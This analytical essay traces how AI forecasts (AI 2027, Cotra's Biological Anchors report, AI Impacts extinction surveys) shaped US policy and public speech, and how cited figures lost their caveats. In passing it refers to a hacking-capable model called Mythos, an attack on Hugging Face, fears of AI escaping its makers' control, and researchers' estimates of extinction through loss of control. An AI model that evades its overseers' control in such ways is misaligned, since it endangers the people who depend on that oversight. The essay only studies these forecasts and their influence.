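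Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates back during 2025, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Kokotajlo attributed the change to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Their main evidence was the *time horizon*, the research group METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, in human working time. It was now doubling every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also said that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released before Mythos, had impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would have to be.

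This is an example of the upper arrow in the diagram. New models led the forecasters to revise their forecast in the same month that a newer model alarmed the White House. The forecasters' stated reasons make it unlikely that the revised forecast influenced Washington or that Washington's alarm influenced the forecasters, though the dates alone might suggest either.

The 2025 revision is a better test because no shock accompanied it. If officials had been relying on AI 2027, some of them should have become less worried when its authors did. Trump's December 2025 order targeting state AI rules is weak evidence of such a change, because the administration had chosen that course before most of the revision. Sacks and others had been trying to get Congress to block state AI laws earlier that year, and members at the June hearing were already debating a moratorium.

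Slower progress in AI could have calmed both officials and the forecasters, so it confounds this test just as a capability shock would, only more gradually. Only the part of the revision that came from better forecasting methods avoids this problem. A lack of response to the revision also doesn't prove that the original forecast had no influence. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and many of them probably never heard that the dates had changed.

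### Whether AI 2027 prepared Vance for Mythos

In February 2025, before AI 2027 came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In May, in the interview where he said he had read the scenario, he worried about people waking up in a world without cybersecurity. In April 2026 he warned chief executives about attacks on hospitals and water plants. By September 2026 he had told a Christian podcaster that some AI companies had a "weird spiritual dark energy", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), and had said that companies should stop if they were building Frankenstein, according to Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026). TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* suggests that he had noticed how far the companies themselves had moved toward supporting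 regulation.

The best case for AI 2027's influence is that Vance recognised Mythos from the scenario. The scenario describes an AI that becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and Anthropic's security researchers gave almost the same explanation for Mythos's abilities. In the scenario, the company later keeps a powerful model from the public, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to about forty organisations. A vice president who had read the scenario a year earlier could have seen Mythos as an early step in that sequence, while someone else might have seen an unusually good security tool. Vance had also been worried about cybersecurity since at least May 2025, and brought up the scenario right after saying so. This would be an interaction of the kind in the first table, in which a forecast seemed to have no effect for a year and then affected how its reader understood a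 shock.

The resemblance between the scenario and later events is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. FutureSearch found other parallels, such as the Pentagon's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which also occurs in the story. These parallels show that AI 2027 anticipated some political developments, and they were part of the reason FutureSearch's own forecaster moved his date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. But a forecast can be accurate without influencing anyone, and the Pentagon knew about the act long before Kokotajlo wrote about it.

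The AI Futures Project also failed to prepare readers of AI 2027 for how much attention Mythos would get. In 2025 the project stood by a prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, partly because it expected companies to keep the scariest abilities secret. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, and bankers and ministers were discussing it within days. A critic on the YouTube channel AI Explained had told the project that it was underestimating how unhappy the public would be about AI hackers.

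The argument that Vance would have said the same things without AI 2027 starts with the briefing. Everything he is reported to have said on the April call follows from what Mythos could do, and a competent security official could have explained that to him in an hour, even if he had never read a forecast. Bessent, who was also on the call, had already warned the banks. Most of what Vance said in September came after the Hugging Face attack, and his Frankenstein remark came days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about superhuman systems. By then, anyone who followed the news had reason to think about AI escaping its makers' control.

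Evidence from Congress also supports the capability-shock explanation. In September 2026, lawmakers and aides from both parties told Sanger and Volz that until the previous week, many members had noticed AI only because voters disliked data centers. AI 2027 had by then been available for seventeen months. Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the Hugging Face attack when he explained why he was worried.

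But the same report also suggests that shocks alone are not enough. The attack happened in July, and the House and Senate mostly responded in September, after Coxon resigned. Members seem to have needed a person to tell them what the attack meant. His warning affected Congress in roughly the way that admirers of AI 2027 believe the scenario affected Vance. This makes their theory more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that the theory is true of Vance.

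Mythos better explains the timing of the June order, and AI 2027 probably made little difference to its contents. The evidence about Vance is thinner. Suppose he had an 80% chance of reacting to the briefing as he did if the scenario had prepared him, and a 60% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so his reaction is only weak evidence that the scenario prepared him. A record of the briefing would be far more informative. Mythos showed officials an AI that could break into computers, while AI 2027 is about an AI that builds its successor. If Vance asked, before anyone else raised the subject, whether Anthropic was already using Mythos to develop its next model, he was thinking about something the demonstration alone would not have taught him.

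## Citation counts and the Biological Anchors report

Vance happened to mention his reading in an interview, but researchers routinely cite theirs, and counting citations is a common way to measure how far research has spread. Citation counts work best for journal articles, and Ajeya Cotra released Biological Anchors as a draft on a web forum. The readers best placed to act on it were colleagues deciding on grants, who had no reason to write a paper about it.

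### What the counts measure

A *scholarly citation count* is the number of later works that list a document in their references. Indexes such as Google Scholar compile it automatically. Two documents are *co-cited* when a third work cites both, and documents often cited together probably belong to one line of research. Overton, a database of policy documents, tracks references in reports by governments, international bodies and think tanks. *Altmetrics* count mentions in places such as newspapers, social media and Wikipedia, so they measure exposure better than use.

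These counts don't distinguish authors who built on a document from those who attacked it. Somebody has to read the sentence around each citation and classify it. A citation is *support* if the author relies on the document for a claim of her own, *background* if it shows where a term comes from, *criticism* if it points out a fault, and *ornament* if deleting it would neither weaken her argument nor leave readers less informed. People will disagree about some cases, so it helps if two people classify the same citations separately and compare results.

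### From brains to dates

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report, according to Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. She set out to estimate when an AI project could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary, explains the method step by step for people who had not read her 200-page report.

She first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it had taken to produce one. That question has several defensible answers, and she gave each a weight.

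| Comparison | What training would require | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
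| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with minutes to days of experience at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, but with days to decades of experience at a time | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these figures were far too low. The *horizon* in the table is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

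She then estimated how much computation a project could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy.

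Combining the two steps gave a chance of about 8% that the affordable amount would pass the required amount before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributed most of the error in Cotra's original date to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had taken the rate mainly from one study of image-recognition programs and then lowered it, and she warned readers that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her work in 2023, expected *effective computation*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. The analyst John Crox later estimated that it had actually grown 10.7-fold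 a year.

In a simplified calculation, the difference in growth rates moves the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon comparison requires 300 billion times as many. Reaching that number takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, which gives a date of 2041, and about 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow.

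Yudkowsky objected to the method itself in a December 2021 essay, calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". As Alexander summarises it, he distrusted the comparisons with brains and expected some new approach to AI to make the arithmetic irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would need until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more modest reading in November 2021, writing in the title of an essay that the method was about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. On that reading, training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when someone could afford it is a rough upper limit.

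Alexander wrote in 2026 that the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, though he thought Yudkowsky had good reasons for expecting an earlier date. Alexander also found that the odd comparisons hardly mattered, since the high and low ones cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replied that the computation AGI requires is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The two sides won't be able to settle how much computation AGI requires until there is an AGI that both recognise and can measure.

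### A draft with several titles

A citation index could easily split references to the Biological Anchors report among several entries, or miss it altogether, because the report has gone by several titles and its text was in a Google Drive folder. Ajeya Cotra announced it in a September 2020 forum post titled "Draft report on AI timelines". A forum editor came across the announcement late and cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum only in December. In a podcast episode with Cotra, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), the host called the report "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, calls it "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors" and dates it July 2020, although the link leads to the September post.

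The forum's list of posts that link to the draft includes some that an index would miss, such as several reviews. But a link may be only a passing mention, since the list also includes a survey of methods for genetically engineering people.

Some early readers left no public record at the time. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the report in April 2020, five months before Cotra posted it, but his review became public only in 2022, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Colleagues who discussed the draft with her without writing anything down will not appear in any count. Citation counts can also understate the influence of a widely adopted idea, because people stop citing it once everyone uses it. Alexander credits Cotra with introducing the term "time horizon", but most people who use it now mean METR's measure, which is a different quantity from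 hers. The term's popularity is therefore only weak evidence that her idea spread.

Citation counts can also overstate influence. Epoch AI's summary called the report probably a major influence on AI safety researchers, but added that few people had likely read it in full. If both are true, many of those who cite it know it from a summary. It may still have changed their minds, but some will have cited it only because papers on the subject usually do.

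The biggest gap in the record is evidence of the report's effect on grants. The public evidence about Open Philanthropy is mainly that it asked for the report and that Cotra cautioned that the conclusions were not yet its institutional view. Epoch AI offered only anecdotal evidence that the results had informed work on AI governance. The report cannot have prompted the foundation's interest in transformative AI, which dates back to at least 2016, when Karnofsky defined the term in a post for it. But its forecast may have affected how the foundation spent its money. An internal memo recommending one set of grants if the median was 2050 and another if it was 2035 would be good evidence of that. Without such a memo, Yudkowsky and his critics have had to rely on private conversations and impressions to argue about the report's control over funding.

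### Work that built on the report

Influence on research is easier to trace because later authors say what they borrowed. Karnofsky wrote at least two essays about Biological Anchors in 2021, and his series *The Most Important Century* links to the report. These writings brought the argument to people who would not have read the draft. But he was a leader of the foundation that had asked for the report, so his essays are poor evidence that it persuaded outsiders.

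Davidson's model is the clearest example of later work building on Cotra's. He kept its structure and added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put newer data into Davidson's model and got 2030. Both men needed the earlier model for their work, so this is counterfactual influence on research, even though both changed the date they started from.

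Epoch AI's connection is looser. Its researchers measure the trends that a model like Cotra's needs, such as the growth of training runs, and she gave them detailed feedback on their summary of her work. Like hers, their own 2023 forecasting model, the Direct Approach, projects spending, prices and algorithms, but it estimates the computation required without reference to brains. Sarma and colleagues reported that the model's median was about 2033 as of March 2026. They called the model methodologically distinct from Biological Anchors, which is fair, though the two share half of their design.

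Other researchers have tested the report's assumptions. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared Cotra's inputs with answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk, but left out the computation required, one of the most important inputs, because the tournament had no question about it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* mentions an allegation that Kokotajlo based AI 2027 on Cotra's model after replacing the biological estimates with his own. Comparing the equations in the two models would test this better than counting how often Kokotajlo cites her.

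Some of this work would probably have happened anyway. A month before Cotra posted her draft, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) published *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda based on a survey of 15 experts. They described existing forecasts that extrapolated the computation used to train leading models, including one from 2018, and cited the same study of image-recognition programs that Cotra used to estimate algorithmic progress. Cotra's contribution was to connect these trends to a date for transformative AI, and someone else might have taken years to do that in comparable detail.

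### A count from the RAND review

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting is short enough that its citations can be counted by hand. The citation counts below include every dated citation in the main text, summary, footnotes, table notes and appendix. Entries in the nine reference lists are counted in a separate column.

| Forecast | Citations | Reference lists | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
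| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | 10 | 5 | Median dates, how far they have moved, and the effect of question wording |
| Biological Anchors | 8 | 6 | Describing computation-based models and their weaknesses |
| Davidson's 2023 model | 6 | 4 | How fast AI might improve once it helps with AI research |
| Situational Awareness | 3 | 3 | The case for short timelines and rapid adoption |
| AI 2027 | 2 | 2 | The most detailed scenario with short timelines |

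Even this small count required some judgement. The citation "Kokotajlo et al., 2025" appears four times. According to the reference lists, it refers to AI 2027 in two chapters and to a December 2025 model update in another chapter and the appendix. The appendix citation ends a sentence about AI 2027, so someone else could reasonably count three. A program that matched only names and years would count four.

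Four of the eight citations of Biological Anchors are background. Sarma and colleagues use one to define transformative AI, two to describe the model, and the fourth to support their claim that such models "are shaping expectations about AI timelines across research, industry, and government". The only works they cite for this claim are the models themselves, which cannot be evidence of their own influence.

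Two more citations support the general points that the field has few independent modellers and that progress depends on more than hardware. The last two concern weaknesses: the model depends heavily on its assumptions, and small changes to them can move the date by decades. None of the eight uses Cotra's date to justify a policy. The review's most direct proposal about Biological Anchors is that independent researchers should try to replicate it.

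Six of the eight citations appear in brackets alongside other works, at least one of which is always by Cotra herself, Karnofsky or Davidson. All three worked at Open Philanthropy, so the apparent agreement among sources is partly one foundation's staff citing its own line of research. Cotra and Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the review, which may have affected what it cites.

Language models wrote most of the review's prose from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human authors then checked every reference. Models are more likely to cite a report that appears often in their training data. The eight citations of Biological Anchors may therefore partly reflect how much people had discussed it online, and they are weaker evidence of its influence on the authors than if the authors had drafted the review themselves.

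### The 10²⁶ threshold

Biden's October 2023 order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's well-known Biological Anchors report, published three years earlier, contained many estimates of training computation, but this does not by itself show that the report influenced the threshold.

The best evidence for this would be a memo from the drafting process that used her report to justify the figure. Dated drafts could show when the number first appeared and who proposed it, and a drafter could say in an interview where it came from. No such memo or drafts appear to be public. The order, like a bill, has no footnotes where a citation could appear. Sarma and colleagues, whose employer reportedly helped draft the order, discuss such thresholds in a footnote. They note that officials can observe computation relatively easily, though it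 is a crude guide to ability. They don't mention Cotra there, but they were not writing a history of the order.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is evidence against the claim. Cotra's lowest median, from the lifetime comparison, was 10²⁸, a hundred times higher, and she gave that comparison a weight of only 5%. An official who trusted her report would not have expected a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to be transformative.

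A determined advocate could still match the report's figures to the threshold, but the match would be very weak evidence, because six comparisons and a free choice of adjustments would let them match many other thresholds too. For example, the lifetime comparison gave about 10²⁷ operations before Cotra adjusted it upwards. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Crox's data suggest, that requirement would have fallen to about 4 × 10²⁵ by 2023. At roughly the rate Cotra assumed, it would have fallen to about 4 × 10²⁶. The threshold lies between these two figures.

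A simpler explanation is that the drafters wanted a round number just above the largest models of the day. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and training Google's PaLM, in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outsiders estimate around 2 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶, the next power of ten, would cover the coming generation of models without imposing duties on any that companies had already released. The drafters may also have found the number in a July 2023 policy paper, in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold regulators might use for frontier models.

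The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This passage is about the danger of AI helping to design pathogens and is unrelated to Cotra's comparisons, so a keyword search for "biological" would return it as a false match.

Cotra may have influenced the order less directly, by helping to make computation the usual measure of progress in AI. This is more plausible than the claim about the number, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues' review of earlier forecasts shows that researchers were using the measure before she published. She would deserve some of the credit for the order's approach if the first proposals to regulate AI by training computation cited her to explain why computation was the right thing to regulate. If they cited her only for a date, or not at all, officials' ability to measure computation would be enough to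 explain the approach.

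## How survey probabilities of catastrophe entered political speech

Cotra's figures cannot be clearly traced into Biden's order, but some numbers are easier to trace. Since early 2023, campaigners, columnists and reporters have told the public that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction, or simply that the chance is 10%. Sanger and Volz opened their September 2026 report on Washington with "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization". Document analysis can show where such a figure started and what each person who repeated it added or left out.

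### Tracing a number through documents

A researcher first collects a *corpus*, a set of texts chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as every US Senate speech and hearing on AI since June 2022. If she collected only speeches that quoted the survey figure, she couldn't tell how often senators discussed AI without quoting it.

She then *codes* the corpus, which means answering the same written questions about every passage. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, did this with three manifestos: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen in favor of faster technology, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute about present harms. One question was whether a text presents AI's development as inevitable or as something people can steer. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories narrow the policies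 that governments consider. But they coded one text per camp and no government documents, so they can't show that any official adopted one of these stories.

For each probability, the coder should record whose estimate it is, what event it refers to, whether the event has a deadline, and whether the figure is a mean, a median or a share of people.

Software can find reused text by listing the overlapping runs of, say, five words that two documents share. The extinction statement of May 2023 has 22 words and so 18 such runs, and a speech that quotes it in full will match all 18. Statistics are harder to trace because people paraphrase them, and a search for "10%" can return claims with different meanings. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, for example, mentions both a researcher's 10% chance of extinction and a forecasting question about a catastrophe that kills 10% of the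 world's population.

The remaining work is to trace each speaker's figure back to the source he names, then to that source's own source, and so on to the original. Shared mistakes help identify which source a speaker copied, just as they help scholars work out which manuscript a monk copied.

### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

The phrase "half of AI researchers" traces back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, a 17% response rate.

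In one of several questions about catastrophe, AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

AI Impacts had used that question in 2016, but its lead researcher, Katja Grace, came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous. She explained in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that she therefore added two questions about extinction. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. Each question went to a random subset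 of respondents. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control.

These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any means. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that people might find a specific scenario more likely than a vague one.

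Only 162 people answered the question about control. If they were a random sample of all the respondents, the share giving at least 10% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show that many respondents were worried, but not to distinguish a median of 10% from one of 5%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a drop from 52% to 48% in the share giving at least 10% could move the median from 10% to 5%.

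### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" that spread widely online. Harris's website claimed that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". According to a sceptical post, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Harris made this survey figure his main argument.

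The phrase "inability to control" shows which question Harris used. It is the only three-word phrase that his sentence shares with that question, so a search for five-word matches would have missed the connection. Harris left out disempowerment, which the question listed as an outcome equivalent to extinction. He also described half of 162 respondents as half of AI researchers, and didn't mention that the answer to the broader question was lower.

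The physicist Max Tegmark then wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". His version no longer mentions control, so it describes the general question, for which the median was 5%, but uses the figure from the control question. He may instead have rounded up the 48% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, in which case he replaced a broad category with one example of it, extinction.

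Newspapers helped the survey reach people who would never have visited the AI Impacts website. Five of the ten citations that AI Impacts lists appeared in the New York Times. Some were careful. The columnist Ezra Klein printed the control question in full, along with the median, but then left out the alternative of disempowerment when he asked whether readers would work on a technology with a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

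In an opinion essay in the same newspaper, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. They did mention disempowerment and attributed the figure to half of those surveyed. But they described the respondents as more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, although AI Impacts had invited conference authors wherever they worked. The comparison with engineers also made the estimate seem more reliable than it was, because AI researchers have no record of past extinctions comparable to the crash records engineers can study.

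Critics also made mistakes. The sceptical post gave the response rate as 4 percent, which is roughly the 162 answers divided by the 4,271 people invited. That counts people who were never shown the question as having refused to answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addressed this kind of misreading in October 2025, using the larger 2023 survey as its example. In that survey, at least 90% of the people shown any given ordinary question answered it, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

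### The statement without a number

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* contains no probability estimate. The center explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that it intended the succinct statement to overcome this.

At least two leaders went on to quote the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that the Commission's documents on AI mentioned nothing like societal collapse as late as 2021. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence in October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He credited it to hundreds of leading experts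 and added that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet.

The statement seems to have spread more among leaders than the survey figure did. Von der Leyen repeated its exact words about three months after it was published, and Sunak did so after about five. No head of government is equally well known for quoting the survey figure, though it was very popular in talks and opinion columns.

Politicians most likely prefer the statement to the survey figure because quoting it commits them to less. A prime minister who cites a 10% risk of extinction will have to explain why he is doing so little about it, whereas one who calls the risk a "global priority" can respond by holding a summit. The statement was also signed by well-known people, including the heads of the companies he would be dealing with. A number is more useful to a columnist, because readers can compare it with the risk of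 a plane crash. These are guesses, but researchers could test them by showing legislative staff both the figure and the statement and asking which they would put in a speech.

Neither seems to have had much effect on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judged the statement the most successful attempt so far to win attention for extinction risk, but found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low. They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The team works in advocacy and communications and was arguing for a campaign about everyday harms, so an independent replication would be useful. The test also came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made the subject less abstract.

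### What witnesses told the Senate

The survey figure is harder to trace in Congress. In the best study of early testimony, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded 15 hours from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included Altman, Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the senators had ample opportunity to hear about extinction.

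Leach found that witnesses told three dominant stories: AI would bring tremendous benefits, nobody could stop its development, and American companies had to lead because the alternative was China. None of these stories was about catastrophe. She looked for widely shared ideas, not particular statistics, so a senator or witness could have quoted the survey without it appearing in her themes. But she would probably have noticed if the figure had dominated the hearings.

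Claims about AI's benefits lost their caveats too, as the extinction figure had. At the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, but said that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach is right that the senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats. But people tend to shorten the claims they repeat, whether hopeful or alarming, so a missing caveat does not by itself show that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone.

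She is less convincing when she says that the senators took these stories from industry. One of her examples is a metaphor used by both William Dally of the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. But Booker used this cliché at the first hearing, four months before Dally used it at the third, so he can't have got it from Dally.

Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, and he knew that experts had called for a pause. He said he didn't expect one to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. He seems to have accepted much of the forecast but rejected the policy that many forecasters wanted.

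### How later surveys moved the number

AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2023, contacting around 20,000 authors from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results from 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. The group added a third extinction question with a deadline of 100 years. The medians were 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for loss of control and 5% within a century. The loss-of-control question again produced a higher figure than the general one, this time with a much larger sample, so noise now seems an unlikely explanation for the difference.

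The wording of the questions also affected how many respondents seemed worried. IFLScience quoted the finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at about 10% or more on the extinction questions, against 38% on the older question about extremely bad outcomes. The same article called the 5% medians "means". The difference matters because in 2022 the mean for an extremely bad outcome was almost three times the median. A picture caption in Gizmodo described the control question as being about extinction alone, again leaving out disempowerment.

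AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general extinction question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

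The median estimate doubled, but opinion shifted much less than that suggests. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, had already given a probability of about 10% or more. The combined share giving such answers therefore rose by at most about ten percentage points, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

The surveys' timeline forecasts are even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 in later surveys. But when AI Impacts asked in December 2024 about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the year was 2098.

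Surveys that ask different questions can seem to contradict these results without doing so. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reported a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities. The definition of catastrophic harm included losses over $100 billion, which could happen without anyone dying, so this estimate isn't necessarily worse than the AI Impacts result. It seems to come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose 272 experts included only nine from frontier AI companies.

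AI Impacts has defended its work against most criticism, often convincingly. Its invitations didn't mention risk, and in 2023 the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI can't have produced the result by themselves. In another experiment, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replied that anyone who meant one in a million would more naturally have entered 0% or 1% than 5%.

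But AI Impacts accepts that summarizing the result as "risk of extinction" can mislead, which is the most important point for tracing the claim from the survey to Harris. The group doesn't know how much of the probability respondents gave to literal extinction and how much to permanent disempowerment, and there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. AI Impacts has also been careless in its publicity. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the fourth survey the largest conducted at the time, although the same page lists the 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents.

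### Ten percent in September 2026

The 10% figure that reached Washington in September 2026 came mostly from one researcher's estimate, not from a survey. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted him correctly, but the summary at the top attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier than the period Hubinger gave. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade without giving a probability, so the summary's writer seems to have combined the two men's warnings.

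| Speaker or document | Whose estimate | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 162 conference authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control | None | Median of 10% |
| Harris, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction through loss of control | None | Half say at least 10% |
| Tegmark, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction | None | Half say at least 10% |
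| Hubinger, 2026 | Himself | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Los Angeles Times summary, 2026 | Several Anthropic researchers | Extinction | This decade | More than 10% |
| Sanger and Volz, opening lines, 2026 | Nobody named | End of civilization | None | Maybe 10% |

Hubinger's claim is stronger than the survey result because he gave a deadline and left out disempowerment. Readers who saw both figures in the same month could easily have thought one confirmed the other.

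Geoffrey Hinton gave a third 10% figure that week, telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate this chance. He was probably responding to Hubinger's estimate rather than offering an independent one, since his answer concerned the same event and period.

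Other insiders gave very different numbers or none. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared human survival to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In 2025, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which may or may not include extinction.

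Politicians have rarely given their own probability of catastrophe. Lina Khan put hers at about 15% in 2023, but she was a regulator, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the Hugging Face attack but gave no probability. Legislators can defend citing an incident more easily than citing a probability, because nobody disputes that the incident happened.

### Whether the figures inform anyone

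The strongest argument that the survey figures inform policy holds even if every individual estimate is badly wrong. AI Impacts points out that people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys show that this is false. Sanger and Volz recalled the "1 percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the attacks of September 2001 that the government had to act on even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. An official who reasons like that would respond to a 5% risk in much the same way as to a 10% risk.

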